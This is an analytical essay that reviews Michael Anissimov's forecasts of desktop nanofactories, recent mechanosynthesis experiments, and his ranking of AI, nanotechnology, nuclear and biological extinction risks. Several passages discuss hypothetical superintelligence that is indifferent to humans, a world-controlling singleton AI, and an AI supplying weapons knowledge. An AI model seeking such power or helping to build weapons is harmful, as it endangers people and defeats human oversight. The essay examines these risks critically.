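Anissimov had expected desktop nanofactories to be possible by 2020, and perhaps by 2010. In the 2000s, Freitas and Merkle led the most direct attempt to develop them, the Nanofactory Collaboration. Nearly all of its work was theoretical. Their basic operation was to carry a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface on the end of a molecular tool, bond the pair to the surface and pull the tool away.

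The hard part is withdrawing the tool, which can hold the carbon only by bonding to it and so may pull the carbon back off the surface. In one set of simulations, a germanium-tipped tool failed to leave the carbon behind four times out of five. In later simulations by the same researchers, it succeeded every time, and only an experiment could show which result was right.

One experimental group, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, attempted this. Moriarty had started out as a critic of the idea. The project began in 2008, and after ten months the group had a few poorly resolved images of the diamond surface and had not placed any carbon on it. Moriarty explained that good diamond surfaces are difficult to prepare and that diamond ruins the microscope's tip. An experimenter working on silicon can restore a damaged tip by pressing it gently into the sample, but with diamond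 the tip has to be moved to a separate piece of metal for repair and then back again. The group switched to silicon and flipped atoms on its surface by mechanical force, which is a kind of mechanosynthesis but does not build anything.

Money was also short. Freitas told the Lifeboat Foundation that a million dollars a year for five years would give a good chance of completing an early experimental phase. He expected a full nanofactory to take 20 years and cost about a billion dollars, according to the Foresight Institute's *advanced nanofactories in twenty years*. In 2014 Phoenix estimated that the world spent around one million dollars a year on the subject, excluding any secret project.

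Drexler's followers often blamed a hostile scientific establishment for the slow progress. The physicist Richard Jones disagreed in Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter*, arguing that proving a Nobel laureate wrong is very good for a scientist's career and that American quarrels could not have stopped researchers in China. He thought Drexler's followers had underestimated the practical difficulties and perhaps learned the wrong lesson from biology. Cells have little in common with a factory full of rigid gears, because they work in warm water, where molecules jostle constantly and parts assemble themselves. Researchers who copied the cell's methods have had more success, producing structures folded from DNA and the particles that deliver messenger RNA vaccines.

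In its 2015 review for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, GiveWell found that earlier official assessments had not settled the matter. In a 2006 report, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences had identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but thought nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such a system. The Royal Society had been dismissive. The five specialists GiveWell consulted generally thought some form of the technology was possible in principle. Drexler and Phoenix believed a dangerous version might take only a decade with substantial investment and an agreed plan, while Jones, Moriarty and the neurotechnologist Adam Marblestone expected it to take longer. The review was brief and relied heavily on Drexler's views, so its lack of a firm conclusion is not evidence for or against him.

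### Carbon on silicon, 2025–2026

Freitas had kept working, mostly out of public view. He put two technical books aside in 2008 to found a company, and received the first patent on diamond mechanosynthesis in March 2010. According to his website, he has also run a firm called Nanofactory CBN since 2017. He and Merkle are among the several dozen people credited on a series of papers from CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, which have changed the state of the experimental work.

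The series began with *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025). An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp needle over a flat surface. The Ottawa researchers instead stand tall molecules on a piece of silicon and move a second, flat-ended silicon chip above them. Each molecule acts as a needle that images the chip, and can also add atoms to it or remove them. Molecules of a given kind all have the same atomic structure, which avoids much of the trouble caused by worn metal needles.

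In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used the method to build with carbon. They covered the chip with hydrogen, which makes it unreactive, and removed two hydrogen atoms where they wanted the carbon to go. They then stripped a protective iodine atom from a tool and, with the voltage off, brought the chip and tool together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre. When they drew the two apart, a pair of carbon atoms stayed on the chip in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. They placed nine pairs in an X and, in other runs, added a second pair to an existing one to make a chain of four carbon atoms.

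Which bond breaks, a problem in the diamond simulations, turned out to depend heavily on the surface. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried the same tool on bare silicon. It left its carbon behind only 54 per cent of the time, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then made a tool to remove silicon atoms, with shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of the germanium. It succeeded in all 163 attempts, 63 at 4 kelvin and 100 at 77 kelvin.

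These experiments used mechanical force to place carbon in a controlled way, which the Nottingham group could not do, though they placed it on silicon rather than diamond. They are still very far from a nanofactory. The X contains 18 carbon atoms, while Anissimov's starting assembler would have about two million. Every transfer of carbon uses up a tool, and none of the equipment copies itself.

Errors would also accumulate. Cowie and colleagues needed four transfers to build two four-atom chains side by side, with success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent, which give about a 70 per cent chance of completing the whole sequence. Even if every step succeeded 97 per cent of the time, a sequence of a hundred would finish without a mistake only about one time in twenty. Blue and colleagues removed some stray silicon atoms afterwards, a first step towards correcting errors. All of these experiments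 took place at 77 kelvin or below, so Freitas's question about room temperature remains open.

In July 2026, the statistician Cosma Shalizi added to the web page *Nanotechnology* (1995) his conclusion that molecular technology had "very much not developed along Drexlerian lines". That is still a fair description of the field, but the Ottawa work makes Drexler's route harder to rule out. The Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company paid for that work, and the researchers have electronics and quantum devices in mind, so its backers also look rather like Foresight's responsible mainstream.

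### The missed dates

Anissimov's timetable was wrong. Nobody had a nanofactory in 2010 or 2020, and nobody has one in December 2026. Kurzweil was also too optimistic, expecting full molecular nanotechnology by about 2025. The long struggle to place a few atoms supports Hall's view that physical engineering is slow, and is a good reason to discount any date Anissimov gave.

The delay in building a nanofactory does not show that one would be safe. Anissimov's claims about copying and cheap weapons concern what would happen once the machine existed, and no experiment has tested them. The delay also doesn't settle his argument with Hall about speed, because Anissimov had said that the difficulties would come before the first nanofactory. But if every setback belongs to that earlier stage, nothing can count against his prediction of a sudden spread until somebody finishes the machine.

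The delay does weaken Anissimov's case for urgency. A worldwide authority over designs made more sense in 2005, if the machines were five or fifteen years away, than it does while researchers are placing carbon two atoms at a time. The specialists who spoke to GiveWell thought a sudden leap in dangerous capability was extremely unlikely to surprise anyone watching closely, unless a government was working in secret. Phoenix listed what to watch for before factories could multiply: nanoscale computers, assembly lines in place of a single moving arm, and materials strong and conductive enough to make them from. The Ottawa group still builds with one chip, which it moves in hand-picked steps over one molecule at a time.

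## How he ranked artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and biotechnology

Anissimov called nanofactories the most dangerous technology humanity had ever faced, but he ranked artificial intelligence above them. *Immortalist Utilitarianism*, his essay on Lifeboat's website, lists four existential risks over the next 30 years "in ascending order of probability and severity": a genetically engineered virus, nuclear war, nanotechnology, and a superintelligence indifferent to human beings. He seems to have written the essay in 2004, the year it gives as the present.

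He thought a nuclear war was unlikely to kill everybody, though it might set civilisation back thousands or even millions of years. Nanotechnology could produce large weapons within hours. A superintelligence could redesign itself, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next, so people would soon be helpless if it did not value their survival. He did not explain why he considered this worse than nanoweapons. One possible reason is that a war between states usually leaves survivors on the winning side, whereas an indifferent superintelligence would have no reason to leave anyone alive.

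Ranking probability and severity on one scale is odd, because a more probable risk can be less severe. In 2004 a nuclear war could have started on any day, while the two risks he ranked above it depended on machines that did not exist.

The phrase about the most dangerous technology comes from Anissimov's undated essay on nanoweapons, so he may have changed his mind. He more likely used it for emphasis, since he ended the same essay by warning of both "superintelligence and nanotech arms races".

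A second list by Anissimov, in *Classifying Extinction Risks*, sorts eight man-made dangers by how easily he could explain them to the public, so its order is not a ranking of the risks. It begins with engineered viruses, engineered bacteria, synthetic life, nanoweapons and runaway replicators. It ends with three kinds of runaway intelligence: an enhanced human, a mind copied into a computer, and finally an AI. Anissimov had written the list by April 2008, when Wang (2008) reproduced it in *Disruptions from small recessions to extinctions*. He also remarked that nanoweapons were "not a risk right now", since nobody had the technology to make them.

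### Which technology would produce the other

In the last entry of his June 2004 list of nanotechnology's dangers, Anissimov explained how cheap computing could lead to a hostile AI. He thought that the AI researchers of the 1970s could never have succeeded, because their computers had about the power of an insect's brain. He assumed that 10¹⁷ operations a second would surpass a human brain, and expected even a primitive nanocomputer to reach that speed while fitting in a shirt pocket and drawing ten watts. Surpassing all of humanity would take about 10²⁷ operations a second, ten billion times as many. At the same efficiency, a machine that fast would fill a building and draw a hundred gigawatts. He thought a network of nuclear reactors or 10,000 square kilometres of solar panels could supply that power.

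With that much computing power, designers could build an AI without understanding intelligence, by trying vast numbers of designs until one worked. Such a search would find a capable AI, but benevolence requires a complicated set of goals that is unlikely to turn up by accident. The AI might eliminate humanity as a side effect of pursuing other goals.

Capable AI has since been built on ordinary silicon chips, without nanocomputers. Anissimov acknowledged that Phoenix had allowed for this possibility. Anissimov's worry about the method has held up better. Developers now train neural networks by automatically adjusting billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than writing its goals by hand. Measured errors guide each adjustment, and developers also train their systems to behave well, so this differs from the blind search he described. But developers still rely on enormous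 computing power and only partly understand the results.

By 2009 Anissimov also thought that the most direct route to nanofactories might be through superintelligence. In the GOOD series, he and Mijic considered whether slow humans and their factories would hold a superintelligence back. Anissimov argued that it could build its own self-copying manufacturing equipment, and thought it would probably make much faster progress than people.

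Both claims can be true, since either technology could speed up the other, but they have different consequences for policy. If nanocomputers come first, controlling nanofactories would also delay AI. If superintelligence comes first, human regulators would have to enforce their rules against something much smarter than they are. Anissimov recognized this problem in 2004, when he asked how long restrictions on nanofactories would hold up against people with enhanced intelligence and answered, "My bet is not very long." This problem is a serious weakness in his proposal for a central authority over designs.

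### Superintelligence as the remedy

He concluded in the same 2004 article that coping with nanotechnology would require "true superintelligence, nothing less", because any other solution would suffer from human error, irrationality and slowness. He expected superintelligence to be feasible within two decades. Following the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he hoped designers could make a good outcome more likely by carefully specifying a "seed AI", an AI built to understand and improve its own design.

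He therefore wanted people to build artificial intelligence, the technology he ranked as most dangerous. Bostrom had given a reason for doing so in a 2003 paper that Anissimov cites. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive it and then survive superintelligence, but a friendly superintelligence that comes first can deal with nanotechnology. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 per cent from nanotechnology and 20 per cent from AI. Humanity's chance of surviving is then 72 per cent if nanotechnology comes first and 80 per cent if AI does.

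The comparison assumes that AI is equally risky in either order. If hurrying to build AI raised its risk above 28 per cent, letting nanotechnology come first would be safer. The slow progress of nanotechnology also removes most of the reason to hurry, because it makes little sense to accept a large risk now to guard against a machine that may be decades away.

### The singleton

The dispute with the Foresight Institute in April 2009 was partly about this remedy. Anissimov had written that self-replicating constructors would bring near-certain disaster. According to Foresight, he concluded that the world needed a singleton, a single top-level power able to prevent any challenge to itself, and that it might have to be a self-improving AI. Foresight quoted him only on the disaster claim, so the rest is an opponent's summary, though it fits what he had written in 2004.

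Foresight called this "a wildly illogical leap" and complained that almost the only step in between was the observation that terrorists exist. The complaint is fair, because near-certainty depends on numbers that neither side gave. Foresight's own percentage implies 2,000 dangerous owners among 200 million. If each had a one in a thousand chance of causing a global disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year would be about 86 per cent. If good defences cut each owner's chance to one in a million, the yearly chance would fall to 0.2 per cent, or about 10 per cent over fifty years. Whether disaster is nearly certain therefore depends on the defences as well as on the existence of replicators.

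Foresight next replied that the world already had a singleton, the United States government, which had shown that it would act against even minor programmes to build weapons of mass destruction. Foresight also thought that no new AI was likely to depose that government without a struggle, especially since the American military was the leading funder and user of AI research. But the United States was not a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because it was willing to act against challenges but could not prevent them all. North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 despite years of American opposition, and Russia and China had arsenals that the United States could not remove.

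The institute's best answer was the supervising software it wanted in each factory. Anyone who could build an AI capable of taking over the world could presumably build a specialised one to supervise a factory, which is a much smaller job. That AI could consult other AIs and human experts online. This would give nobody supreme power, but the shared network would be a target. The Lifeboat Foundation worried that attackers might one day alter what nanofactories produced worldwide.

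The Lifeboat Foundation was also wary of a singleton. It accepted that a single world government could reduce some risks, but saw in it "a frightening potential for oppression and destruction", partly because other governments would resist. More fundamentally, such a power might not hold together. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) disputes the assumption that power and thought can be fully organised within one stable agent. If they cannot, a singleton might bring the dangers of conquest without lasting protection, whether its rulers were people or machines.

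### Biotechnology

In 2004, Anissimov ranked biological risk lowest of the four. An attacker would need biologists able to engineer a new virus, expensive equipment, specific knowledge of viral genetics, and a way to weaponize and deliver the virus. He called these "nontrivial barriers, thankfully".

He also denied that terrorism was an existential risk, and credited the argument to Tom McCabe. An unsigned post from the Lifeboat Foundation similarly argued that terrorists have political aims, which require survivors. The post added that an engineered virus is just as deadly wherever it comes from, so its makers' motives offer limited reassurance.

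In August 2010 he wrote a blog post about a *Wall Street Journal* report on bioscience and fears of terrorism. That October, a blogger recommended it in *Good Read on Future Risks, with Practical Actions* (2010) as "another good post" on the growing risk of genetically engineered violence. He was still writing about the subject, then, but the recommendation doesn't indicate whether he had moved biology up his list. The blogger's main worry was that fear of such attacks might lead to a hastily built singleton, with the bad planning and poor testing common in large projects.

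The Lifeboat Foundation ranked biology higher than Anissimov did. It began its proposal for defences against nanotechnology by calling biological weapons and emergent disease probably the most immediate danger to life on Earth. It also quoted Kurzweil's warning that the tools and knowledge for making a pathogen were more widespread than those for making an atomic bomb. This is consistent with Anissimov's order, because the most immediate danger may not be the greatest over 30 years.

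Lifeboat Foundation readers agreed with Anissimov about biology. In January 2008 the foundation asked them to divide an imaginary $100 million between studies of existential risks. After 80 votes, they had allocated $23.9 million to biological viruses, $8.8 million to grey goo and $8.5 million to unfriendly AI. Asteroids received more than grey goo and AI combined. Preferences about research spending are a poor guide to probability, however, and the nanotechnology option left out the arms race that worried Anissimov most.

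### Extinction before ageing

*Immortalist Utilitarianism* was aimed at people who hoped to live for centuries, and most of its calculations support them. Anissimov measured satisfaction in "utiles" and gave an ordinary 80-year life about 6 million. He then considered cryonics, the freezing of a body at death in the hope that future medicine can revive it. If cryonics led to another 10,000 years of life, it would be worth about 750 million utiles. Even a one-in-10,000 chance of success would be worth roughly 74,000, well above the 10,000 he allowed for the cost.

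Next he imagined giving a million dollars to the biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey's campaign against ageing. The gift would cover 2 per cent of the cost of a project with a 25 per cent chance of success, and five billion people might eventually live for 5,000 years. But this would be useless if humanity destroyed itself first. Anissimov thought the same million would do far more good if it could reduce the chance of an existential disaster by 0.0001 per cent, because the future might hold quadrillions of lives.

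He did not present the calculation, but it can be done from his figures. The gift to ageing research would give long lives to an expected 25 million people. Cutting the risk by one in a million would save an expected billion lives out of a quadrillion, which is forty times as many. If only the six billion or so people then alive count, however, it would save about 6,000, and ageing research would help about four thousand times as many. His conclusion therefore depends on giving possible future people the same weight as those already living, which somebody who became interested in life extension to avoid dying might reasonably refuse to do.

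Anissimov's calculation also depends on the danger being temporary, and he wrote of passing "beyond the threshold of risk". If humanity instead faced a 10 per cent risk of extinction every century, for ever, it could expect to survive nine more centuries. Removing this century's risk completely would raise that to ten, a gain of one century, which is nowhere near quadrillions of lives.

Even people who care about the distant future may not accept that reducing existential risk comes before everything else. According to Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, the main defence of that priority is the view that the future will almost certainly be either nearly worthless or worth some specific, very large amount. If surviving futures could differ greatly in value, improving them might matter as much as making survival more likely.

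Anissimov's argument from neglect is stronger, and doesn't depend on figures in the quadrillions. He thought companies and governments already had powerful reasons to develop life extension, while everyone left preventing extinction to somebody else, which he called the "loafer problem". This is a good reason to put additional money into a neglected field, but not to stop work on ageing.

He went further in a later blog post, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *The Lifeboat Viewpoint*. If people cured ageing only to destroy themselves a few years later, he wrote, the cure would be "worse than useless". He preferred to overinvest in preventing extinction and return to work on ageing once the risk was under control. People who could not live that long should use cryonics. He was asking old people to give up a lot, since in his earlier example he had given cryonics one chance in 10,000, though he meant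 that figure to be very conservative.

Fight Aging! replied that people have historically organised against such threats as they became apparent, and that Lifeboat was part of that process. It saw a greater problem in overreaction and the exploitation of people who understood the threats poorly, while research on ageing remained slow and underfunded. This reply is reasonable for dangers that give plenty of warning, as nanotechnology has, but much weaker for a danger whose first clear instance could leave no chance to respond.

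### Putting numbers on the risks

In 2010 Anissimov urged futurists to "stick your neck out" and state probabilities. He had worked on a forecasting website, The Uncertain Future, and admired experts who were willing to give figures. Even if a number is wrong, other people can record it, check it and revise it as evidence arrives, which is much harder to do with a phrase like "pretty likely".

His own essays on extinction do not meet that standard. The one-in-a-hundred chance in the nanoweapons essay and the 0.0001 per cent reduction in risk were both hypothetical. The 2004 list gives a ranking but no figures. The closest he came to an estimate for nanotechnology was "near-certain" disaster, the kind of phrase he later criticised.

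Such estimates are hard to make well. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods* quotes Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions cannot be tested by experiment, "at least not more than once". The Lifeboat Foundation's *Existential Threats Outlook* ranked threats by their chance of killing everyone within 25 years, and claimed to calculate those chances from scientific statistics. Astronomers have such statistics for asteroids, but none exist for wars fought with nanofactories.

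A survey from a 2008 conference at Oxford is the nearest thing to a contemporary check on Anissimov's ranking. Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk* reports that participants put the chance of human extinction before 2100 at 5 per cent from nanotechnology weapons, 5 per cent from superintelligent AI, 2 per cent from an engineered pandemic and 1 per cent from nuclear war. They agreed with him about the top two but put biology above nuclear war. The organisers advised taking the results "with a grain of salt", and people who attend a conference on catastrophe may be unusually worried about it.

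Biology looks much more dangerous when disasters short of extinction are considered. *Good Read on Future Risks, with Practical Actions* reports that more than half of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance that a single engineered pandemic would kill a billion people, and at least a 30 per cent chance that one would kill a million. Anissimov's low ranking of biology is therefore easier to defend as a judgement about extinction than as a guide to the source of the next great disaster.

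### The order in 2025 and 2026

Artificial intelligence now worries far more prominent people than nanotechnology ever did. In *ASI existential risk*, an April 2025 essay on artificial superintelligence, the physicist Michael Nielsen quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying it might be sensible to stop developing such systems, and another pioneer, Yoshua Bengio, as giving around a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. Nielsen also says that distinguished scientists disagree enormously on the question. Bengio's figure is for catastrophe, so it cannot be compared directly with the 5 per cent for extinction in the 2008 survey.

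Nielsen argues that superintelligence is dangerous largely because it would make other dangerous technologies easier to create. An AI could cause a disaster without turning against people, by giving them the knowledge to cause one. Anissimov had made part of this argument in 2009, when he suggested that superintelligence might be the quickest way to a nanofactory. But Nielsen's version is a problem for Anissimov's remedy, because an obedient, well-behaved AI would not be enough to keep the world safe if its users could ask it for weapons. It would have to refuse them and stop them from using other AIs that did not refuse, which would again require the singleton.

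The same reasoning implies a greater risk from biology. Two of the barriers Anissimov listed in 2004 were kinds of knowledge, which a capable AI could supply more easily than laboratory equipment or a means of delivery. More generally, according to the review *Extinction of the human species*, new technology will probably make even more devastating weapons possible.

Experts can also misjudge technologies they already have. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The bomb's designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, and the unexpected fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. If the people who built a bomb could be this wrong about it, estimates for machines that nobody has built deserve much less confidence.

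Molecular manufacturing is no longer as great a danger as AI for the next few decades. AI is already widely used and improving quickly, while mechanosynthesis has barely begun. Anissimov was right to rank superintelligence first, but the gap between first and second is now much wider than his list suggested. Nanotechnology could still become dangerous sooner than its current progress suggests if AI solves the engineering problems, so any estimate of its risk now depends heavily on how AI develops.
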